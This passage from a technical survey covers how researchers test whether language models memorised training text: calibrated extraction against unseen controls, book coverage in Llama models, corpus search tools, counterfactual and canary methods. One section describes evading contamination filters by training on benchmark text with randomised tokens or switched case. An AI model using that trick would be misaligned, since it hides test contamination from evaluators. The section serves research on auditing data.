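The probability needed as evidence of memorisation depends on how well the model predicts similar text that it never trained on. Cooper and colleagues develop this point in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. A passage may have a high probability because the model memorised it or because text of that kind is easy to predict. The model can't have memorised text it never saw, so the scores of such text show how high a probability can be through predictability alone. If a passage scores clearly higher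 than comparable unseen text, the tester can conclude that it was in the training data and that the model memorised it, and only then should its probability be called an extraction probability.

This comparison makes special rules for particular kinds of prompt or text unnecessary, because copying from the prompt, counting and following a template also raise the scores of unseen text, which raises the threshold. Brunson's remark likewise makes such rules unnecessary for the prompt search.

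To turn the argument into a test, the researchers fix the model, the prompts and the scoring method, then score $N$ control passages that the model can't have trained on. A candidate $s$ gets the value

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}$$

If $s$ is another unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so the chance that it ranks in the top $K$ is $K/(N+1)$. With 5,000 controls and a false positive rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, and a candidate must beat the fifth-highest control. The lowest false positive rate possible with 5,000 controls is about 0.02%.

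Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using the same Wikipedia passages as in their greedy test. They subtracted the false positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold to get a calibrated memorisation rate.

| Suffix length | Probability needed at a 0.1% false positive rate | Equivalent per token | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 99.5% | 1.06% |
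| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 79% | 2.64% |

Longer suffixes reveal more memorisation, even though the model completes fewer of them, because short suffixes are too easy to guess. With a one-token suffix, greedy decoding was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. At 50 tokens, the model almost never gives a control suffix a high probability, so a much lower probability is enough to indicate memorisation. The conventional threshold of 0.1% is more than 100 times higher than this experiment required.

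A baseline also helps when comparing models. Larger models predict all text better, which raises their raw scores whether or not they have memorised more. When the experiment used ordinary sampling and a false positive rate of about 0.08%, the calibrated rates were 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for the 13B and 3.70% for the 32B. The two larger models differed noticeably only at looser thresholds.

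### Choosing controls for flagged passages

The guarantee depends on choosing the controls in the same way as the candidates. When the candidates come from a detector, they will include many templates and counting sequences, which could easily beat a baseline made from ordinary Wikipedia prose. The tester should therefore run the detector on unseen text too, and use the passages it flags there as controls. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, finding 5,000 controls means scanning about 500,000 unseen passages.

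The false positive rate also applies to each candidate separately. In the earlier example, a detector produced 9,990 false flags among a million passages. Even with well-matched controls, about 10 of them would pass a completion test with a 0.1% false positive rate. Keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5% requires many more controls. With a standard correction for multiple tests, 5,000 are enough for only 250 candidates.

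Suitable unseen text can be difficult to find, because even text published after the model's training cutoff often quotes older text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained material from before the cutoff. Most of the 12 had very high scores, which raised the threshold and caused the test to miss real memorisation. Removing all 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

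A mismatch in topic or style can cause the opposite error. Recent articles may be harder to predict because they are about people and events that do not appear in the model's training data. The threshold would then be too low, and the test would accept too many passages. The recent Wikipedia articles that Duan and colleagues found to overlap little with the Pile may have this problem.

Some texts have no good unseen match. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, and a new software licence is likely to borrow its wording from old ones. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader comparison, such as other unseen mysteries, and stating clearly that the claim depends on that comparison. If a model's developers don't disclose its training data or a reliable cutoff date, the tester may also be unsure whether the controls are unseen.

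### Books in open-weight models

An average completion rate can be very misleading for books. Cooper and colleagues took their 200 test titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure books, as well as works by authors who were suing Meta.

Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix above a chosen probability. Three models gave very different results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit:

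| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

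Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, even though its extraction rate on random sequences from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Larger models also do not always memorise more of a particular book. At the 50% level, Pythia 12B covered more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

Every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that the model can write out the book in one run. Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly complete *Harry Potter* in a separate experiment.

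They ran two kinds of control. The first used Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole in-copyright books. Phi 4 completed text in only four small areas of Coates's book, including quotations from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had very probably seen these elsewhere. A completion can therefore show that a model memorised some words without showing which document they came from.

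The second control used four books published in 2025, after the Llama models being tested were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix reached the 0.1% probability threshold. In one novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the highest suffix probability across about 62,000 windows was around one in ten quadrillion.

These controls suggested that 0.1% was far stricter than necessary. In the later work, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four books by comparing it with a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, took its highest remaining score and rounded it up to a power of ten. The coverage figures are for Llama 3.1 70B:

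| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | one window | not reported |

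Unlike the Wikipedia test, this one has no known false positive rate, because each threshold is the highest score in a single book, and another control could easily have scored higher. With a longer prefix, the highest-scoring window in *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached about $10^{-16}$, well above all four thresholds. But raising the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* to that level still leaves 55.6% of the book covered, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

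A 50-token suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ averages about 38% per token. The model predicts it better than any comparable new prose, but nobody could get the model to produce it by sampling. At 1,000 attempts per second, reaching a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage "extractably memorized" only if the model predicts it better than the baseline and can also produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

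With a limit of 100,000 attempts, this second condition reduces the coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* from 68.5% to 12.3% for exact copies. Allowing up to five token edits raises it to 18.7%. Beam search recovered almost as much, 10.4% for exact copies and 17.1% with edits, using about as much compute as 20 samples. It also found some passages that random sampling would probably have missed in 100,000 attempts.

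### Production models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private and reveal few or no token probabilities, so a tester has to measure how much text in the output matches the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied four such models and obtained copyrighted text. As a control, they used a book published after the models' training cutoffs.

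The control is especially important here because outsiders can't inspect the training data, and a long series of prompts can reveal parts of the target text. If the same procedure produced long matches with the new book, the prompts would be the likely source. A small amount of matching text is harder to interpret, since a company's filters can block a passage that the weights contain. Differences in matching text between production models may therefore be due to their safeguards as much as to what they memorised.

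### When the model does not complete the passage

A model may have memorised a passage even if it fails the completion test. The *Gatsby* sentence fails the standard greedy test, even though Llama 1 13B writes it out exactly about one time in seven. Other passages fail with a 50-token prefix but succeed with an 800-token one. Where the prompt begins can also affect the result, as it did for Merullo and colleagues' edited model.

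The order of the training data may also affect recall. Later updates could weaken a model's memory of a passage without removing it entirely, and a test on the finished model can't distinguish a partly forgotten passage from one the model never stored. If the developer has published checkpoints from earlier in training, as Pythia's did, the tester can run the same prefix through them and see whether any of them completes the passage.

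Later tuning can also hide stored text, because a model trained to hold conversations may answer a prefix, summarise it or refuse to continue it, and all three count as failures. Further training might reverse this effect. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, claim that fine-tuning can activate verbatim recall of copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues object that the paper's main measure counts any run of five words as a match and that there is no comparison with unseen text. It is therefore uncertain how much recall fine-tuning restores.

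Recording the suffix's probability makes a failed completion test more informative. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is below the conventional 0.1% threshold but more than ten times the threshold from the Wikipedia experiment. If a suffix scores no higher than the controls from several starting points and with prefixes of different lengths, there is no sign of memorisation under those conditions. This result is useful to someone worried about leaks because it limits how often the tested prompts would produce the passage, though it sets no limit for other prompts or for a copy of the model that someone has trained further.

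## Searching the training corpus for the passage

A completion test can show that a model predicts a passage far better than comparable text it never saw. If the developer has published the training data, a researcher can also search it for the passage. Scanning trillions of tokens for each query would take too long, so search tools sort the corpus once and then look passages up, as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

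### How a suffix array works

Take the six-word text "the cat and the cat slept". A suffix is everything from one of the words to the end, so this text has six. A suffix array records where each suffix starts, in alphabetical order of the suffixes:

| Place in the sorted list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | and the cat slept |
| 2 | 2 | cat and the cat slept |
| 3 | 5 | cat slept |
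| 4 | 6 | slept |
| 5 | 1 | the cat and the cat slept |
| 6 | 4 | the cat slept |

The array contains only the middle column (3, 2, 5, 6, 1, 4), because the program can read any suffix from the original text given its starting position.

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other in the sorted list. To find the first one that begins with "the cat", the program starts near the middle, at place 3. "Cat slept" comes before "the cat" alphabetically, so the first match must be in places 4 to 6. The program then checks place 5, which begins with "the cat", so the first match is in place 4 or 5. Place 4 holds "slept", which comes before "the cat", so the first match is in place 5. A similar search finds the last match in place 6. The phrase therefore occurs twice, starting at words 1 and 4.

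Each comparison halves the number of places left to search, so doubling the corpus adds one comparison. Searching six positions takes three comparisons, and searching 5 trillion takes about 43, because $2^{42}$ is 4.4 trillion and $2^{43}$ is 8.8 trillion.

Even when a phrase is missing from the text, the search can show how much of its beginning occurs there. "The cat purred" does not occur, but alphabetically it belongs between places 5 and 6. The suffix that shares the longest opening with it must be one of those two neighbours. Both start with "the cat", so the longest match is two words.

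### Infini-gram and OLMoTrace

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) that together contain about 5 trillion tokens. Their search engine, infini-gram, needs seven bytes of storage per token, or about 35 terabytes for all four. It counts the occurrences of a string in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds, whether the string has 2 tokens or 1,000. It also returns the position of every occurrence and can retrieve the documents and details such as their web addresses.

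Infini-gram compares tokens rather than letters, so it can miss a match. Another model's tokeniser may split the same words differently, and so may infini-gram's own if the query starts in the middle of a word. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by indexing the raw bytes of the text. Its index is compressed to 44% of the text's size and covers 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three web crawls from 2025. The compression makes searches slower, and a 1,000-character query can take 25 seconds.

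A researcher with a flagged passage can enter it directly. Someone who has only a model's answer doesn't know which parts of it to search for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended infini-gram to find them:

1. Starting from each word of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of text that occurs word for word in the training data. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.
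2. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long runs of rare tokens.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer.

For the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, the system searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. It takes 4.46 seconds to process an answer of typical length (458 tokens).

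OLMoTrace is less suited to confirming a recited paragraph. Its runs can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so a paragraph copied whole appears as separate sentences, and the user has to open the document to see whether those sentences occur together. Unhighlighted text may also be in the corpus, because the second step discards most of the runs. Infini-gram is better for checking a flagged passage because it can search for the whole passage at once.

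Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves are not necessarily what caused the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, however, describes the process as identifying and attributing memorised content. One of the matching runs of words in the review's example, a short biography of Celine Dion, is "performing at a young age and gained", which a model could write about many singers without having memorised a biography of any of them.

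### Searching for altered copies

Small differences in wording can greatly change the results of an exact search. In FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of educational web pages, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a search tool that allows for changed, added and missing words.

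SoftMatcha 2 represents words as vectors, with similar meanings close together. It lists the words similar to the first word of the query, keeps those that occur in the corpus, and extends each one with words similar to the next query word. Most combinations drop out early because they don't occur in the corpus. This keeps the search fast, and 95% of the test queries on FineWeb-Edu took less than 0.28 seconds.

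Yoneda and colleagues searched for 2,564 benchmark questions in FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 and the tolerant search flagged another 36. They checked those 36 by hand and confirmed 29. In 18 of these the wording differed slightly, for example by a comma, while in the other 11 the corpus contained the same problem with different numbers. The tool compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

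*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for longer texts, such as book chapters. It converts every run of four words into a number and keeps a selection of these numbers as fingerprints. The selection rule guarantees that two texts with nine consecutive words in common share at least one fingerprint. The tool then looks for chains of shared fingerprints that occur in the same order and with nearly the same spacing in both texts. A hyphen or missing word removes a few shared fingerprints but leaves most of the chain.

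This approach allows for changes developers make when preparing web pages for training, such as removing menus and standardising quotation marks. Olsen and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish altered copies from paraphrased or reshuffled texts, which should not count as copies. The AUC was at least 0.99 on all three corpora. Counting shared fingerprints alone gave an AUC of 0.335 on scientific papers, worse than guessing, because the reshuffled texts kept so many original phrases. The copies shared about half a page with the original, so the approach may be less accurate for a 50-token passage. Olsen and colleagues also tuned its settings on examples generated in the same way as the test examples.

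### Confident text with no match

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether a model's certainty reliably indicates that its output has a source in the training data. They used Pythia 6.9B and chose 40 Wikipedia articles from the Pile on each of four subjects: genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They prompted the model with an excerpt of 20 to 40 tokens from each article and generated five continuations per excerpt.

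They then selected the stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 90%, which averaged 12 to 14 tokens. They split these stretches into overlapping six-token windows and looked up the windows in the Pile with infini-gram.

| Subject | Windows | No match in the Pile | 1 to 49 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 62% | 24% |
| Drugs | 988 | 33% | 17% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 64% | 19% |
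| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 75% | 17% |

Wuhrmann and colleagues summarise the share of windows with no match as 30% to 60%, but their figures range from 33% to 75%, with 59% overall. About 20% of the windows had fewer than 50 matches, which they consider few enough for a person to read. The remaining windows, including half of those about drugs, were common phrases or standard text found in many documents.

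Some of the unmatched windows may be in the Pile, because Pythia and the index used different tokenisers. Other features of the experiment raised the match rate. About a fifth of the windows partly repeated the prompt, which itself came from the Pile. If all of these matched, the rate among the rest was only about a quarter.

The 90% figure also overstates the model's confidence. The researchers calculated probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If only one other token were possible, 90% at this temperature would correspond to about 82% at a temperature of 1.

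A model's certainty when predicting a passage is poor evidence that the passage has a source in the training corpus. Wuhrmann and colleagues illustrate high-confidence text with the phrase "decryption key to decrypt the information", which is easy to predict in an article about cryptography whether or not anyone has written it before.

A match for such a short window is also weak evidence. Liu, Min and colleagues ran infini-gram on human-written text held back from the Pile, after removing documents from the index that overlapped heavily with that text. At half or more of the positions in this unseen text, the six preceding tokens occurred somewhere in the index. Pythia's confident windows matched the Pile no more often than new human writing does, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of text.

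### Misleading matches and missing sources

Longer matches are much less likely to occur by chance, but boilerplate and filled-in templates also produce them. A match on such text is weak evidence of which document, if any, was the source.

A search can also miss a real source. An extra space, an extra line break or different capitalisation may change the tokens. A translation shares almost no strings with the original, so the researcher has to search in each language separately. Programmers can rename variables without changing what the code does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming broke long matches into short fragments that many files shared. After renaming, OLMoTrace ranked the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens much lower than a rival method did.

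Checks for near-duplicates catch only some of these cases. *INFUSER* (2026) compares documents by their 13-word sequences, and acknowledges that this finds near-copies but not paraphrases or summaries. Searching by meaning catches more cases but takes far more computation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used this method to look for benchmark questions in the training data of OLMo 3. It searched all the data from the later stages of training but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data. The search found several logic puzzles word for word, but a text that appeared only once in the pretraining data would have had a 99% chance of falling outside the sample.

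Saying only that a passage "is in the corpus" is too vague to be useful. Researchers should give the length of the longest unbroken match and the share of the passage it covers. They should count separate documents as well as occurrences, since one page may repeat a phrase 40 times. They should also describe those documents and say whether the match continues beyond the passage, which would suggest a copy of a longer work rather than a shared phrase.

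An entry might read: "The longest match covers 58 of 64 tokens. It occurs three times in two documents, both copies of the same newspaper article, and continues for several paragraphs." If there is no match, the entry should state which corpus and tokeniser the researcher used and whether the search allowed for altered wording. Running the same search on unseen text of the same kind shows how long a match must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

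### Removing the text and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed infini-gram and OLMoTrace) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that even a perfect search for exact copies can give a misleading answer. They identified text that a model could complete, deleted it from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

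The original models used GPT-2's design, had up to 2.8 billion weights and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these sequences.

Deleting every exact copy of the completed sequences removed about 0.05% of the training tokens. The retrained model still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences, or roughly 60,000. This share was similar for models of all sizes.

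Stricter filters also deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The strictest filter removed about 31% of the training data. The model retrained on the remaining data still completed about 1% of the sequences, or some 1,500, even though that data contained no five-token run from any of them.

Near-duplicates explain many of the completions that survived the exact filter. One was a version of the Declaration of Independence that read "all men (and women) are created equal". Deleting that version presumably left the original wording in the corpus. Many others were website boilerplate, such as study guide citations that differ only in title and dates.

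The passages that passed the strictest filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue by rule, including alphabetical indexes and a ten-times table. One printed exception is a numbered list of American presidents with their dates of office, which the model must have learned as facts, presumably from pages that set them out differently.

The researchers searched for near-duplicates of only six surviving sequences, because the search was so resource-intensive, and found some for all six. They also tested whether the surviving sequences were predictable in general by giving them to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu, and by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each continued a pattern. By all three measures, stricter filters left a larger share of predictable sequences. As in Carlini and colleagues' test with GPT-2, the comparison models may have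 trained on some of the same texts.

The test required only 25 tokens, half the usual length, so the 40% is not a general error rate for completion tests. Some of the other 60% may have failed because of random differences between training runs rather than because the text was gone.

### Why no single n works

An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and researchers often define membership by whether two texts share one. In Liu and colleagues' version, a sequence $x$ is a member of a training set $D$ if

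$$\text{n-grams}(x)\cap\bigcup_{y\in D}\text{n-grams}(y)\neq\varnothing$$

The sequence $x$ is a member if at least one run of $n$ tokens from it also occurs in some training text $y$. If $n is the full length of $x$, a single changed word prevents a match. If $n$ is 5, almost any paragraph of ordinary English is a member, because it will contain a common phrase. The retraining results show that no value in between works well. When $n$ is large, the definition can miss near-duplicates, and even $n=5$ leaves some completions unexplained.

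Developers who report removing benchmark questions from training data can mean quite different things, because their rules for detecting overlap vary. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared runs of 50 characters and those of Llama 3 for shared runs of 8 tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token runs in a test question. The filter that Liu, Min and colleagues used for infini-gram also counts 13-token runs, but removes a document only if at least 80% of the document's own runs occur in the test set. Beam's rule would remove a long web page that contains a complete copy of one short question, but the infini-gram filter would keep it.

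Someone could also exploit these rules. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a news article, which the models had almost certainly never seen. They fine-tuned the models on as many as 2,000 altered versions of each text. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. No single version contained the text, but even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to write it out word for word. Randomly switching between capital and small letters also usually worked, because it changes the tokens almost completely. Cutting the text into pieces of 25 tokens mostly failed.

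A developer could train a model on benchmark questions in this way, and an exact search of the corpus would find nothing. A search that allowed a few edits, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' definition of membership does, would catch the altered Declaration but not a text with half its tokens replaced. Liu and colleagues argue that membership should cover groups of similar texts, and that no measure of similarity between two strings is enough if it ignores how the data was prepared.

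A completion still has some value as evidence. Liu and colleagues found no sequence that a model seemed to have composed without a pattern or similar text to work from. If a model completes a long and distinctive paragraph, its training data very probably contained a closely similar passage, whether or not an exact search finds one.

### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders without access to the training data have to rely on substitutes, the simplest of which is searching the web for the passage. Finding it shows that the text was available but doesn't prove that the developer collected it. A page that appeared after the model's release may contain the model's own output. Failing to find the passage proves little either, because pages disappear and, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out, search engines may leave out results.

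A public corpus is a better substitute in one respect, because it doesn't change and other researchers can repeat the search. One example is RedPajama, whose creators modelled it on Meta's description of its LLaMA data. Such a corpus still differs from the one the model trained on, so a match makes it more likely that the passage was in the training data but doesn't prove it.

Publication dates are more useful for ruling a document out than for showing that it was in the training data. A document written after all of a model's training data had been collected can't have been part of it, although its wording may be older. Liu, Min and colleagues combined infini-gram's counts with the predictions of Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia articles that were newer than the corpora in the index. This lowered perplexity by 3% to 6% in four of the five months they tested, so the new articles shared enough wording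 with older text to improve the predictions. A document from before the cutoff could have been in the training data, but most documents on the web are older than a recent model and no developer uses them all.

A lawsuit can provide much stronger evidence, because a court may order a developer to let the other side inspect its training data. The search then covers the actual corpus, or at least the parts the developer kept and handed over. Such inspections are usually confidential and limited to the works in dispute, so other researchers can't check the result or look for different passages. New rules may make more information public. Olsen and colleagues mention the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, but add that a particular text would be hard to find even if a developer published everything, since the training copy may be split across several documents or mixed with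 other material.

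## Comparing with a model that never saw the text

Even if a model completes a flagged passage and a search finds that passage in its training data, the model may not have needed to train on it. It could have filled in a template or used wording from other documents. To settle whether training on the passage made the completion possible, a researcher can run a counterfactual test, which compares the model with one trained the same way but without the passage.

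### Averaging over many models

A comparison of just two models is unreliable, because even two training runs on the same data give slightly different results. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore define counterfactual memorisation as the difference between two averages:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = E_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right] - E_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'),x)\right]$$

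Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on a set of documents $S$, and $M$ is its performance on passage $x$. The first average is over training sets that contain the passage, and the second is over sets that don't. Performance is per-token accuracy, the fraction of tokens in the passage for which the model's top choice is correct, given the true text before each token.

For example, a researcher might train eight models, four of them with a certain news paragraph in their data. Those four predict 100%, 98%, 96% and 98% of its tokens correctly, an average of 98%. The four without it score 45%, 40%, 43% and 40%, an average of 42%. The paragraph's counterfactual memorisation is 0.98 − 0.42 = 0.56. Two other texts might give very different results:

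| Text | Average accuracy with it | Average accuracy without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News paragraph | 98% | 42% | 0.56 |
| One copy of a common licence | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Counting sequence | 100% | 100% | 0 |

All eight models have memorised the licence, but the licence scores close to zero because the models that didn't train on this copy trained on others. The score measures what one document contributed. To test whether the models needed to train on the licence at all, the researcher would have to remove every copy and near-copy.

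Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million weights on each of three collections of about 2 million documents. Each model trained on a random quarter of its collection, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. This meant they could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection.

In the news collection, a report printed in capitals scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and template articles on share options scored about 0.04. Among about 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). Completion tests show the opposite pattern, because models most often complete text that occurs many times.

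A high score doesn't mean a model can reproduce the document. If training on a document raises accuracy from 30% to 70%, the score is 0.40, but a model that gets three tokens in ten wrong will rarely get 50 in a row right. The models were also trained for 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual for large models, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a large model memorises.

### Two copies of one model

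Huang, Yang and Potts use a design that needs less compute in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They start two copies from the same Pythia checkpoint. The control copy continues training on the next part of the Pile, and the treatment copy trains on the same text in the same order, except that chosen sequences replace some of it at regular intervals. The 100 chosen sequences came from sources such as news, novels and code published after the Pile's cutoff, and none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a shuffled version of each sequence.

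They first looked at how often memorised text occurs in ordinary training data. Of a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, 94% appeared at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the full set of 98 million. The researchers read through the rarer 6% and found four explanations:

| Type | Share | Why the sequence looked like rare memorised text |
|---|---|---|
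| Template | 54% | The prompt usually supplied the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies had different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text was a numbered list or repeated itself |
| Composition | 8% | The model could combine common patterns, as with the medical abbreviations |

The model had memorised some of these sequences, such as Bible verses with unusual line breaks, from copies that the count missed. It could already produce others at a checkpoint saved before it reached them in training.

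Huang and colleagues then tested single exposures directly. They put a new sequence into one batch, trained for 200 steps and regularly measured the longest stretch the model could reproduce. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of 12 tokens at its peak, compared with about 5 for shuffled text. Pythia's real batches held 1,024 sequences, each about nine times as long, so the new text took up roughly 70 times as much of a batch as it would in normal training. The experiment's learning rate was also about twice Pythia's. Models of this size are therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary 50-token passage from one exposure, though much larger models might.

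The 2.8B model had memorised longer stretches of text after 20 occurrences than the 160M model had after 40. Later checkpoints memorised more than earlier ones, and shuffled text was usually harder to memorise. A model that predicts language better apparently has less to store about each passage.

### What the recited tokens depend on

To test how much a recitation depends on the prompt, the researchers replaced the hidden state of one prompt token at one layer with a state from unrelated text. If the model then failed to produce the next memorised token, that token depended on the replaced state. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much", "thank" depended on "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" in the prompt. "Much" depended only on "thank" and "very". Across 50 sequences, fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation went on.

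The later tokens may still have needed memorisation, since they could depend on the prompt through the recited words in between. The control copy, which never trained on the memorised sequences, gives better evidence that some tokens didn't need it. It correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in those sequences. A recited passage can therefore contain many tokens that the model would have predicted without memorising them.

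For the other three quarters, Huang and colleagues copied internal values from the treatment copy into the control. This could make the control produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the control used its own weights for the next calculation in that layer. Much of the computation behind recitation is evidently ordinary language processing, at least in the 160M model they used for this test.

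The prompt doesn't have to be exact either. Stanford AI Lab reports that "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" also leads to the memorised ending. Varying the prompt matters most after someone has tried to remove a text from a model. After two such attempts on GPT-Neo 125M, the model could still complete 22% of passages in full with the original prompts and 56% with altered ones.

### Planted strings and exposure

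Outsiders can't usually train a second copy of a company's model, but someone who supplies training text can plant a canary, a random string that should occur nowhere else. After training, the tester calculates the model's loss on the canary and on all the other strings that the same random process could have produced, and ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest. Exposure converts the canary's rank into bits:

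$$\mathrm{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\mathrm{rank})$$

With $N$ = 1,000,000 candidates, rank 1 gives an exposure of about 20 bits and rank 1,000 gives about 10. A canary the model never trained on has an even chance of ranking in the top half, so an exposure of 1 bit is no evidence of memorisation. If there are too many candidates to score, the tester can estimate the rank from a random sample.

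Exposure can detect a partial memory that is too weak for the model to recite, because the canary only has to rank above its alternatives. The alternatives have the same format as the canary, so familiarity with the format doesn't favour it. Measures without such alternatives are easier to misread.

Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, give three examples of this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries. Each answer contained some fixed wording followed by 16 random hexadecimal digits, which are the secret. They then trained the model further on data without any canaries and compared three measures of whether its memory had changed:

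| Canaries and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole secret | Secrets recited before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100%, 88% |
| Text canaries, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, 100% |
| Partly learned image canaries, then screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, 0% |

The first 20 tokens of each text canary include only 9 of the secret's 13 tokens. In the first row, the damage was to the secret's last token, so the 20-token measure missed it. In the second row, about 99% of the rise in that measure came from the fixed wording before the secret. In the third row, the measure fell as if the model's memory had improved, but the loss on the whole secret rose and the model still couldn't recite any canary. Testing alternative secrets would show whether the model had learned something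 about the real ones or only about their format.

Fan and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results of 34 combinations of canaries and further training, and each change is an average over only three runs. Two smaller models did not reproduce all three patterns. The examples therefore show that such disagreements can happen, but not how common they are. They are also a good reason to measure the whole secret and to generate the text as well as calculate its loss.

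### Why proof of membership needs randomness

A copyright owner usually has no canary in the disputed text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that without a canary, no membership test can prove that a company trained on the text. Proof would require knowing the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would wrongly flag a model trained without the text. That rate is a probability over many possible training runs, and an outsider has only one finished model.

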